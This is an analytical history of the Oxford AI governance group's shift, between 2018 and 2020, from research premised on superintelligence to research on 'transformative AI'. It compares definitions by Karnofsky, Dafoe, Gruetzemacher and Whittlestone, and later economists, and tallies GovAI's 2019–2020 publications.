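# From "Superintelligence" to "Transformative AI" in Oxford's AI Governance Research, 2018–2020

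## The Oxford group and the superintelligence premise it began with

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments, companies and international bodies should handle artificial intelligence. It began as part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small University of Oxford institute that studied humanity's long-run prospects. FHI's most widely read work on AI concerned superintelligence, which its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Between 2018 and 2020, FHI's governance researchers stopped basing most of their work on the assumption that superintelligence would arrive. They wrote instead about "transformative AI", which is defined by the size of its effects on the world, and gave more attention to policy questions that were already open.

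The researchers may have changed their terms because they revised their beliefs about how suddenly powerful AI would come, because they wanted policymakers who found talk of superintelligence strange to listen to them, or because their funders preferred the newer vocabulary. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the surviving documents are better evidence of what the group wrote than of why. The clearest statement of the superintelligence premise the group began with is a chapter that Bostrom wrote with two colleagues, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn.

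### FHI and its governance group

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, initially for three years. The fullest account of its internal history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a final report by a long-serving researcher who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Sandberg recalls that in its first years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a central subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

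FHI's researchers came to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because someone would still have to make sure developers used it. Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who had studied the causes of war, including reputation and honour as motives, joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program. Flynn had a law degree from Yale and had first come to FHI as a volunteer, doing basic office tasks. Ben Garfinkel, who had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, was a founding member of the Yale research group that, by GovAI's account, evolved into the Oxford centre. He became GovAI's acting director in 2021 and still leads it.

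Sandberg and GovAI explain the centre's departure from Oxford differently. Sandberg writes in retrospect that it left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy's administration. GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a more specific reason. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, but the university would not let him hold both posts. The two accounts are compatible, though only the second was written at the time. FHI closed less than three years after the centre left. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts.

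| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | A research group on the global politics of AI forms at Yale; Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn write the first version of their chapter |
| 2017 | Dafoe joins FHI to lead its Governance of AI Program and, in July, finishes a first draft of a research agenda |
| 2018 | Dafoe founds GovAI within FHI and, on 27 August, issues version 1.0 of the agenda; the three authors revise their chapter |
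| 2020 | Oxford University Press publishes the chapter; in September Dafoe posts an essay on the theory of impact behind the group's research |
| 2021 | GovAI becomes an independent non-profit organisation |
| 2024 | FHI closes on 16 April |

Dafoe's agenda, *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), and essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), share a main title.

### The vocabulary of the debate

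Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. A superintelligence would be far more capable. Usage varies a little. Dafoe's agenda applies "AGI" to any system that reasons broadly across domains, even if it reasons less well than an adult. He also deliberately uses "advanced AI" loosely, to mean systems substantially more capable than those of the time, however general or narrow they are.

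Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability well above the earlier trend. Growth can be very fast without being discontinuous, as in an economy or a technology that doubles every month. Dafoe illustrates how a jump can happen with a simple model in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs, MIN(X, Y, Z). If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0, and years of further investment in Y and Z would not raise it. If X then rises to 1, progress jumps to 1. This would happen if computing power sat idle until someone found the right algorithm.

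An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, producing very rapid gains in capability. It is one route to a fast takeoff. The idea goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. It matters politically because whoever enters the loop first may pull far ahead, even from a small initial lead. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

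Two further ideas, existential risk and longtermism, explain why a group of academics would spend years on a scenario they could not show to be likely. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Dafoe (2017) combined the two in a talk to an effective altruism conference. If only a billion people lived on Earth at any time for a billion years, there would be 10,000 trillion future lives. Cutting the probability of extinction by one part in ten trillion would then be worth a thousand lives in expectation. Dafoe told the audience not to take the figures too seriously and offered them as an aid to thinking. By this reasoning, a scenario can deserve careful study even if it is unlikely, provided the stakes are high enough.

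### An assumed superintelligence

The chapter applies that attitude to public policy. Its first version, from 2016, was titled *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2020 as *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), in a collection on the ethics of AI. Grants from the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute partly supported the chapter.

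The paper describes cheap, generally intelligent machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions may quickly build better ones, plausibly in an intelligence explosion. Other technologies would then advance faster too, and economic growth would rise, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. The paper assumes that something like this will happen within the century and explicitly declines to argue for it. Readers who find the assumption incredible can treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. For those who give it some positive probability, the paper is meant to open a conversation about what may become the most important policy issue of the later part of the century.

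Although the paper mostly declines to argue for its premise, a footnote cites surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, and put a 75% chance on superintelligence within thirty years after that. The footnote shows that specialists shared the premise, but does little to show that it is true. Dafoe himself warned in his agenda that such forecasts are not especially reliable, since nobody knows whether the people who gave them are good at estimating probabilities.

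### The "vector field" method

After fixing the scenario, Bostrom and colleagues ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the policy preferences people already have, whatever those are. They take this approach because what counts as good policy depends on one's values, and people's values differ. The alternatives were to defend one set of values and derive policy from it, or to work out what each of several sets implies.

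X is the weight that a person thinks states should give to some goal under present circumstances, and Y is the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The analysis looks for a function f, which depends on Y, such that the same person should give the goal a weight of f(X) once those circumstances hold. A vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way and how far the holder of that position ought to move.

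In the simplest case, f adds a constant. Suppose a libertarian gives economic equality a weight of 1, a social democrat gives it 6, and the special circumstances call for adding 2. Their weights become 3 and 8. They disagree as much as before, but an adviser can tell both of them to care about equality more than they do now. In harder cases, f changes what the goal means, so that some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others matter more.

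This approach is useful only if f has a pattern. The authors concede that if superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, f would be no better than a lookup table, and analysts would have to go back to arguing about values one at a time. They also exclude patterns that no one would welcome as a general rule. For example, if the new circumstances gave A more reason to attack B, and B more reason to attack A, the common advice would be to put greater emphasis on attacking each other.

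A reader's summary posted online, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, took the method to rest on the modest assumption that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that the method also needs facts to matter to people in a shared way. Someone who thinks about politics in terms of material consumption and someone who thinks in terms of dignity and relationships may both respond to the same fact, but in largely unrelated ways. This is a good objection, and *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* can answer it only case by case, by finding goals on which the views of people with very different outlooks do shift in the same direction.

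### Economic equality as a worked example

Their best case concerns equality. They suppose an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year, plus healthcare and other services far better than any now available.

The arithmetic behind the supposition starts from a population of 7.6 billion and a 2017 world output of $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. Paying everybody $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion annually, nearly four times world output at market prices. For that to be only 5% of world output, output would have to reach roughly $6 quadrillion, between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, which would take about six doublings. Over the past century output per person has doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings take about two centuries. The paper relies here on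 the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that after the arrival of human-level machines, in the form of emulated human brains, the economy might double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

This changes which policies people's existing views support. A basic income today would provide far less, take a larger share of output and threaten to reduce the supply of labour, so someone who cares only a little about equality has reason to oppose it. In the rich scenario, the same person could have it while giving up almost nothing. The paper makes the same point about foreign aid. If an enormously wealthy state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its GDP, giving that much rather than nothing would matter a great deal, but raising the amount to 10% might hardly matter.

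The paper gives no formula for f in this case, but its examples imply a step-shaped function. Anyone whose X is above zero, however slightly, ends up supporting much the same policy, while anyone whose X is exactly zero stays where they were. In such a world, raising the average level of generosity therefore matters less than reducing the chance that it ends up at zero. The paper calls this aim epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity.

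The argument has limits, some of which its authors state. It applies only to goals that a finite amount of money can achieve and that people oppose, if at all, because of the cost. It will sway a voter who thinks a basic income is too expensive, but it gives a voter who thinks redistributive taxation is unjust at any rate no reason to support one.

A further difficulty is that the scenario requires the wealth to be held by someone who cares at least slightly about others, and the paper gives several reasons why it might collect in very few hands. Machines that replace labour shift income from wages to capital, which people own far less equally. The first developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Automated policing could let a regime survive without the support of the public or even of wider elites. The premise makes a decent minimum for everyone cheap, but it also makes the concentration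 of wealth and power a graver danger than it is now. This is the more complicated kind of f, in which the goal itself changes.

### What the premise brings into view, and what it leaves out

The chapter is most useful on problems that barely exist without the superintelligence premise. Bostrom and colleagues group its recommendations under efficiency, allocation, population and process. The section on population considers digital minds that can be copied at will. If such minds had the vote, a faction could multiply its supporters overnight. A democracy would have to deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or accept that votes go to whoever can pay for the most copies. The section on process raises a similar problem with consent, which much of law and ordinary morality relies on to make transactions legitimate. If an AI system could persuade almost anybody to do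 almost anything, consent would be nearly worthless as a safeguard, and people might need AI advisers or guardians of their own before an agreement could count as valid.

*Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* draws strong conclusions about global coordination from the premise of superintelligence. Suppose superintelligent research led to a cheap, easily built weapon that could destroy humanity. A single failure to stop it would be final, so almost everyone should give international coordination more weight than they do now. That inference is hard to resist, but the paper also calls for "conditional stabilization", which means that somebody must be able to take drastic measures in time if nothing else could avert the catastrophe. The measures it mentions include intensive global surveillance, the suppression of dangerous knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making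 agency at the top. It even allows that it might be right to prefer a path of development on which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, to be used for this purpose if necessary. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a sympathetic response, describes global surveillance as terrible on the face of it and questions whether it is premature to go straight to that measure.

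That reaction points to a real gap. The chapter says little about the many possible arrangements between present-day diplomacy and a single world authority. It treats existing institutions mainly as things that rapid change might overwhelm, with agreements weakening and regulators acting in haste or falling behind. A single sentence near the start mentions autonomous weapons, surveillance, algorithmic fairness and domestic regulation as matters that others have begun to explore. One exception is a footnote in which the authors urge policymakers to put more effort into present coordination problems, partly as practice for larger ones. They do not say which problems or through which bodies, and they leave concrete proposals to later research, reasonably arguing that a good proposal depends on who will carry it out.

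The deeper reason the paper leaves out gradual change is its method. The function f depends on Y, and the paper examines only one Y. Some of its conclusions would hold even if powerful AI arrived more slowly and in pieces. For example, it argues that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI will bear her share of the risk from it and is therefore owed a share of the benefit, which is true at any speed. Other conclusions depend on rapid change. Because events may move faster than treaties, the paper calls for governance that can either change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements in a fraction of the usual time, or slow the technology down. If AI took several decades to transform the world, ordinary negotiation might keep up, and a standing power to impose rules on everyone at short notice could look more like a threat than a safeguard. The policy shift the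 paper recommends would then become smaller or reverse direction.

Dafoe opened the technical part of his agenda by asking whether progress would be sudden or gradual. He explained that if most of the important capabilities arrived at one explosive moment, much of the research he went on to propose, on which kinds of AI would come first and in what order, would be unproductive. If they instead arrive one by one, their order becomes a leading question for policy, which an analysis that starts from finished superintelligence cannot address.

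According to the online notes, the details of AI matter most to the chapter's sections on efficiency and population, while those on allocation and process probably apply to any technological revolution on the scale of the industrial one. If that is right, roughly half of the chapter could have been written about transformative AI instead of superintelligence with few changes beyond the vocabulary, and the group's earlier and later work differ less than the titles suggest.

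The dates also suggest that the group did not simply replace one view with another. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe discussed both the arrival of transformative AI and the voting rules that might govern a superintelligence. His August 2018 agenda has a section on transformative AI, but it also cites the chapter when discussing AI's potential benefits and recommends Bostrom's book as an overview of the field, especially its chapters on the intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage. The chapter's publication in 2020 is weak evidence of what Dafoe, Bostrom and Flynn believed by then, since academic collections are slow to reach print. Their 2018 revision is better evidence, because they reworked the 2016 text's opening and its account of the method but kept the assumption that superintelligence would arrive this century.

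## What "transformative AI" means and where its threshold lies

The term "transformative AI" came from outside Oxford. Holden Karnofsky set it out in a May 2016 blog post, when he led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later funded GovAI and is now called Coefficient Giving. Dafoe was using the term by 2017, and his 2018 agenda gave it a lower threshold than Karnofsky's. Other writers have since raised or lowered the threshold, and some economists now use the term for something very close to superintelligence.

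### Karnofsky's two definitions

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines AI as transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky suggested judging how important a cause could be by asking whether anything in its field could match the most significant developments of the past. For most causes, he thought the answer was no. His candidates for those developments were these two revolutions, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation, and he saw a serious possibility that AI could bring a change as large.

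Karnofsky admitted that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a detailed definition. AI is transformative if it passes any one of these tests:

- Research: AI systems could perform every necessary function of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
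- Jobs: AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or that earned more than half of all wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale.

The short definition of transformative AI and the test of AI-centred technology are capability-neutral, meaning that they depend only on a system's effects and not on what it can do. The jobs test, however, depends only on capability, so a system passes as soon as it can do the work at a competitive price, even if nobody has yet put it to work. The research test combines an ability with a later judgement about historical significance. Karnofsky himself claimed only that the definitions leave open many comparisons between AI systems and human minds,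 so a transformative system might have no consciousness or emotions and might lack many human abilities.

He also noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. He used the detailed definition for the forecasts in the rest of the post. His best-known estimate, a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, is therefore partly an estimate of what machines will be able to do, and quoting it beside the short definition slightly changes its meaning.

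Karnofsky intended the new term to be mostly less restrictive than "superintelligence", "AGI" or "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person). Anything that fits one of those descriptions would probably pass the jobs test. But AI that fits none of them might still transform the world through a few domains while remaining worse than people at everything else. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them.

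Karnofsky gave two reasons for including such systems. The first was that they might bring benefits and risks that differ from those of superintelligence but still deserve attention. The second concerned forecasting. He believed there were many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which did not require machines to reproduce most of what the human brain does. If the older concepts described harder targets, transformative AI should be at least as likely by any given date, and forecasts for those concepts could serve as a rough lower estimate of its probability. In the survey of leading AI researchers that he considered most useful, respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 (taking the median answer) or by 2034 (taking the mean). He put more weight on long private discussions with technical advisers, because he suspected that the survey respondents had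 answered off the cuff.

Neither reason concerns how "superintelligence" sounds to outsiders, though writers may have reasons they don't state.

### Dafoe's intermediate threshold

Dafoe's 2018 agenda quoted Karnofsky's short definition as part of a forecast that AI is likely to precipitate a transition on that scale this century, unless something interrupts development. Dafoe then defined the subject of the research more widely, as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He did so because nobody knew which capabilities would have the greatest effects, so it made sense for researchers to study a broad range.

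Dafoe defended this choice in a long footnote. Writers had used "transformative" for anything from the mundane reorganisation of an industry to a change as large as the industrial revolution. Dafoe reserved "revolutionary impacts" for the top of that range and used "transformative" for impacts of intermediate size. Most of the broader conversation about AI's impacts was not about revolutionary ones, and he argued that a wider concept would let researchers contribute to that conversation and learn from it. But he also thought it might distract them from the most important impacts and dilute their efforts.

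Dafoe added that the intermediate definition would help researchers notice small events that lead to very large ones. Most people who saw the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines would not have thought them revolutionary. Another footnote gives examples of such misjudgments. After Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, it took about ten years for a major funder to recognise its promise. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, but two years later the brothers built a plane that flew.

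These examples are good reasons to study small beginnings, but they do not quite support a lower threshold. Steam engines did lead to a revolutionary impact, so even a researcher who cared only about revolutionary impacts would have had good reason to study them. The intermediate threshold adds only the developments that never have more than an intermediate impact. To justify studying those, a researcher has to argue that they matter in themselves or that they alter the larger risks.

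Dafoe did not say how large a "radical" change must be. The best clue is the agenda's introduction, which compared the effects AI might soon have with "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution". The arrival of nuclear weapons therefore seems to be near the lower end of the changes he had in mind. His examples, which fit that reading, include new tools of state repression, radical changes in job security, and shifts in the balance between attack and defence or in the security of a country's nuclear deterrent. None of these obviously requires a machine with general intelligence.

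Karnofsky's definition requires that AI "precipitates" a change, while Dafoe's requires only that it "could lead to" one. This lowers the threshold a second time, though by an unknown amount because Dafoe attached no probability to "could". The sensible reading is a serious chance, since many ordinary technologies would qualify if any chance were enough. Dafoe also allowed that several small capabilities might become transformative only in combination. This is a problem for every definition of the form "AI that does X", because there may be no single system that fits it.

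The new definition still included superintelligence, but as one case among many, whereas Bostrom and colleagues had built their whole analysis on it. In the same part of the agenda, Dafoe wrote that machines vastly better than people at all important tasks would enable changes more profound than either historical revolution.

### The wording of 2019

The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) moved from the intermediate threshold back to Karnofsky's level of change, though without mentioning the agricultural revolution. Its *About us* page describes transformative AI as advanced systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound" as those of the industrial revolution, and a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe on American attitudes to AI uses the same words. The definition keeps Dafoe's weaker verb, "may", and "long-term" allows the effects to arrive late.

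Dafoe put his name to both thresholds within about a year, which counts against the idea that the group simply lowered its threshold in 2018 and kept it there. But one of the two appears in a sentence introducing an organisation to the general public, which is weaker evidence of considered opinion than a footnote written to settle the question.

The fullest attempt to sort out the confusion came from outside Oxford, in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019). They compared four existing definitions and found them too loose for forecasting. They thought Dafoe's was close to circular, because it explains "transformative" using the word "radical". A comparison with the industrial revolution avoids the circularity, but it is far from obvious what would make a change comparable or how AI would bring it about.

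Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed irreversibility as the core of the idea. A technology is transformative if it causes a change in some important part of life that society cannot easily undo, often because it locks in a particular path. Their example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and survives even though many people think its layout is poor. Transformations differ in how many areas of life they reach, how basic those areas are, and how large and fast the change is. Nuclear weapons suddenly and fundamentally changed the calculations behind great-power conflict, but affected fewer parts of life than electricity did.

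On this basis they distinguished two levels. Transformative AI leads to change comparable to that caused by a single general-purpose technology, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine or nuclear power. Radically transformative AI leads to change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Within the lower level, they separated AI that transforms one important domain, as drone swarms might transform warfare, from AI that changes most sectors at once. Dafoe's comparison with the nuclear revolution puts his threshold at the lower level, while Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to their radically transformative AI.

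Their paper also supplies the argument missing from Dafoe's footnote. They say that merely transformative technologies have always come before radical transformation, as plant domestication came before settled civilisation and steam power before the factory age. How societies handle the earlier stage could affect the risks of the later one. They add that transformative AI might cause a permanent catastrophe without ever becoming radical, for instance by making nuclear or biological risks worse. If either claim is right, a researcher who cares only about the most extreme outcomes still has reason to study intermediate ones. However, the historical claim rests on two cases, the same two that define the category.

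### How readers understood it

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across Karnofsky's short definition misunderstood it, unless they already knew the organisation's work. He thought the misunderstanding reasonable because the widely used phrase "fourth industrial revolution" sounded much like Karnofsky's and usually referred to a far smaller change.

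To correct the impression, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before written records. A change comparable to the first industrial revolution would be far bigger than the arrival of electricity or computers.

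His claim about readers rests on Open Philanthropy's own experience rather than a survey or count. It is still plausible, partly because the original post was not entirely consistent about how large a change it meant. One of Karnofsky's illustrations of transformative AI was a speed-up of scientific progress comparable to the Scientific Revolution, which hardly registers on Muehlhauser's chart beside the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky was referring to scientific progress and the chart measures human welfare, but a reader could easily think the term meant a smaller change. Dafoe's hope of joining a wider conversation carried the same risk, since the other participants may have taken "transformative" to mean something much milder than he did.

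### How economists use the term in 2025 and 2026

Many economists have since adopted the term, but they have not settled on one meaning. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) gives the most measurable definition. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If it normally grew by 1% a year, the threshold would lie between 3% and 5%, and output from the same inputs would double in roughly 14 to 23 years instead of 70.

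The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, also edited a collection of conference papers. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they define the term by capability and say they asked contributors to suspend disbelief and assume that a very powerful technology already exists. One of their descriptions of it is the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They take this to mean millions of systems that match or surpass the world's best minds in virtually all cognitive domains while working ten to a hundred times faster. This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Their method is also close to his, since he and his colleagues assumed the technology and asked what would follow.

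*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) sets a still higher threshold, using the term to mean AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans can. Karnofsky's jobs test required AI to do only about half of the world's paid work, at roughly human cost. He introduced the term as less restrictive than AGI, but this paper's definition is at least as restrictive as AGI.

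Others use it loosely, as the name of a field. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys models under the heading of transformative AI, including some in which wages rise and others in which they stagnate or collapse. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title but refers to "transformative effects" in only the most extreme of its three scenarios for the United States. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, enough to double in about five years, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

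The table compares these definitions. "Actual" means that the change has to happen, and "possible" that it only has to be a real prospect.

| Definition | Size of change required | Actual or possible? | Does it mention capability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, short (2016) | Agricultural or industrial revolution | Actual ("precipitates") | No |
| Karnofsky, detailed (2016) | The same, except that the jobs test sets no size | Actual, except that the jobs test needs only the ability | Yes: scientific research, or about half of paid work |
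| Dafoe (2018) | "Radical" change, apparently from the nuclear revolution upwards | Possible ("could lead to") | Only that the AI is "advanced" |
| Center for the Governance of AI (2019) | Industrial revolution | Possible ("may be") | Only that the AI is "advanced" |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative (2019) | Electricity, the combustion engine or nuclear power | Actual ("lead to") | No |
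| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative (2019) | Agricultural or industrial revolution | Actual ("lead to") | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) | Productivity growth at least 3 to 5 times the historical average | Actual | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues | None | Ability only | Yes: the level of the best minds in virtually all cognitive domains |
| *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) | None | Ability only | Yes: every economically valuable task |

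Nobody can confidently apply a definition that requires an actual change until that change has happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that they can only hypothesise about which systems will belong at which level, and that a technology placed at one level may turn out to belong at the other. Karnofsky wrote his detailed definition partly to help people judge, at a given moment, whether transformative AI had already arrived. The jobs test makes that possible by specifying what AI must be able to do, so it is not neutral about capability.

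Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that he did not necessarily expect people to feel the full impact within two decades, only that by then AI might have more or less locked it in. On that reading, AI can become transformative years before any statistic shows it. Statistics may also miss the change altogether. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, who argue that GDP, designed for an industrial economy, systematically omits free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If so, even the productivity threshold is less objective than it looks.

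### Four hard cases

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, keeps it secret and never uses it. It is not transformative under Karnofsky's short definition, because it has not precipitated a transition. It is transformative under his jobs test if it could do the work at about the cost of employing people. It also meets Dafoe's definition, since it could obviously lead to radical change, but it meets neither of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's. Dafoe's definition is the useful one for anyone trying to prepare for the technology, because governance should cover a machine that could upend the world next week. Dafoe also observed that if governments merely believed AI had great military or economic potential, that belief could set off a heavily funded race and break up the current world order. So if the secret got out, the machine might precipitate a transition even if it was never used.

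Karnofsky plainly wanted to include an AI that automated research but no manual work, as his example of the hypothesis-generating system shows. Yet such an AI might not pass his research test, which requires AI to perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided. That might be possible without hands in mathematics or software, but chemists and biologists also have to handle materials, so a purely cognitive system could fail the test in the fields where a new technology would matter most. It would also fall short of the definition in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, because it could not do every valuable task.

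Whether such a system would have transformative effects is an empirical question, and economists have begun to model it. Korinek and colleagues find that automated research adds surprisingly little by 2030. Physical tasks remain a bottleneck, and the faster discovery of ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1% even in their extreme scenario. They call this a likely lower bound because their model stops in 2030 and omits some of the feedback from AI research to further automation. The result does not rule out transformative effects from automated research, but it shows how a system could meet Dafoe's definition for years before it met Karnofsky's short one.

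The definitions differ most on surveillance AI that entrenches several dictatorships. Dafoe's covers it, since "power" is one of his three kinds of change and "robust totalitarianism" is one of his four sources of catastrophic risk. Karnofsky named surveillance in his detailed definition but said that whether a leap in surveillance would be transformative depended on how it played out. A handful of entrenched regimes would probably not match the industrial revolution, while a permanent worldwide loss of political freedom might. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would ask whether the change was irreversible, which they note depends more on politics than on technology. The productivity threshold would exclude the case, because a country can become a lasting tyranny without unusual growth in output. That is a serious defect for a group of political scientists and a good reason to prefer Dafoe's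 wording to the economists'.

The last case is present-day AI. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and AI agents were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. These systems are transformative by Dafoe's definition, since they are far more capable than anything that existed in 2018, which makes them "advanced AI" in his sense, and it is hard to deny that they could lead to radical changes in wealth or power. They do not meet Karnofsky's research test, at least not yet, because the agents perform only some of a scientist's functions and a mathematical proof is not a technology that people credit with transforming civilisation.

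Economic data do not show a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that there had been no widespread displacement of workers, although an AI-related employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. Korinek and colleagues describe the labour market effects so far as relatively muted, which they say could mean either that AI's economic effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much more extreme change. In July 2026, more than 200 economists signed a statement warning of a possible transformation larger and much faster than the industrial revolution (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, told Lichtenberg (2026) that it was extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what would happen next. It is too early to tell whether the systems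 of 2026 were transformative under Karnofsky's short definition, but researchers who use Dafoe's can start work on them now.

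## The turn to policy questions that were already open

Dafoe's broad definition of the subject allowed his group to study existing rules, companies and weapons, and to look among them for near-term levers. A near-term lever is a policy, norm or institution that people can act on today and that may also affect how they handle later AI. A safety standard or a company's binding promise can be one.

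Researchers take up present-day policy questions for different reasons. In 2020 three members of GovAI wrote in the *Washington Post* about protecting privacy in coronavirus contact-tracing apps, which was worth doing whatever became of AI later. Another researcher might study today's AI because the rules people write for it will limit or widen their choices about its successors. A third, concerned mainly with an extreme future, might draft a commitment now because nobody will agree to it once that future looks close. All of this work would look "near-term" in a list of publications, but only the newspaper article can be justified by its effects within the year.

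### What the group published in 2019 and 2020

A rough count from GovAI's annual reports for 2019 and 2020 gives 24 works. The count includes everything the reports present as a major report, an academic publication or a technical report, and excludes op-eds, talks and the separate lists of affiliates' work. It includes technical reports because the 2020 list mixes them with academic papers. A work that appears in both years, or in both a long and a short version, counts once, under the year that first lists it.

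The works are sorted here using GovAI's own summaries. A work counts as superintelligence-premised if its analysis starts by assuming superintelligence, and as conditional on transformative AI if its proposal would have little point without such AI. Work on existing AI, foreseeable improvements to it, or the institutions around it counts as current AI or policy. Five works were not about AI and need a separate row.

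| Category | First listed in 2019 | First listed in 2020 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence-premised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional on transformative AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| About current AI or policy | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Not about AI | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, which dates from 2016, is the only work premised on superintelligence. The two conditional works are the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extreme profits, and Cullen O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, on how to write agreements that survive the arrival of advanced AI. The sixteen works on current AI or policy include a survey of 2,000 Americans and studies of China's AI strategy, corporate patents, antitrust law and privacy. Three of the works not about AI are on war and coercion, Dafoe's earlier field.

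Some placements are doubtful. Jade Leung's doctoral thesis uses the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography to work out who will control AI as it matures. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* concerns abilities that machines will need as their role grows, and a paper on data efficiency considers what would happen if researchers could train systems on much less data. A report on technical standards deals with existing institutions but is written with later AI in mind. Moving all four to the conditional row would bring it to six works and leave twelve in the row for current AI or policy. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is the hardest to place. It isn't about AI, but it argues that some level of technology would by default devastate civilisation, which is close to the fear behind the superintelligence chapter. Even if it counts as superintelligence-premised, that row would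 contain only two of the 24 works.

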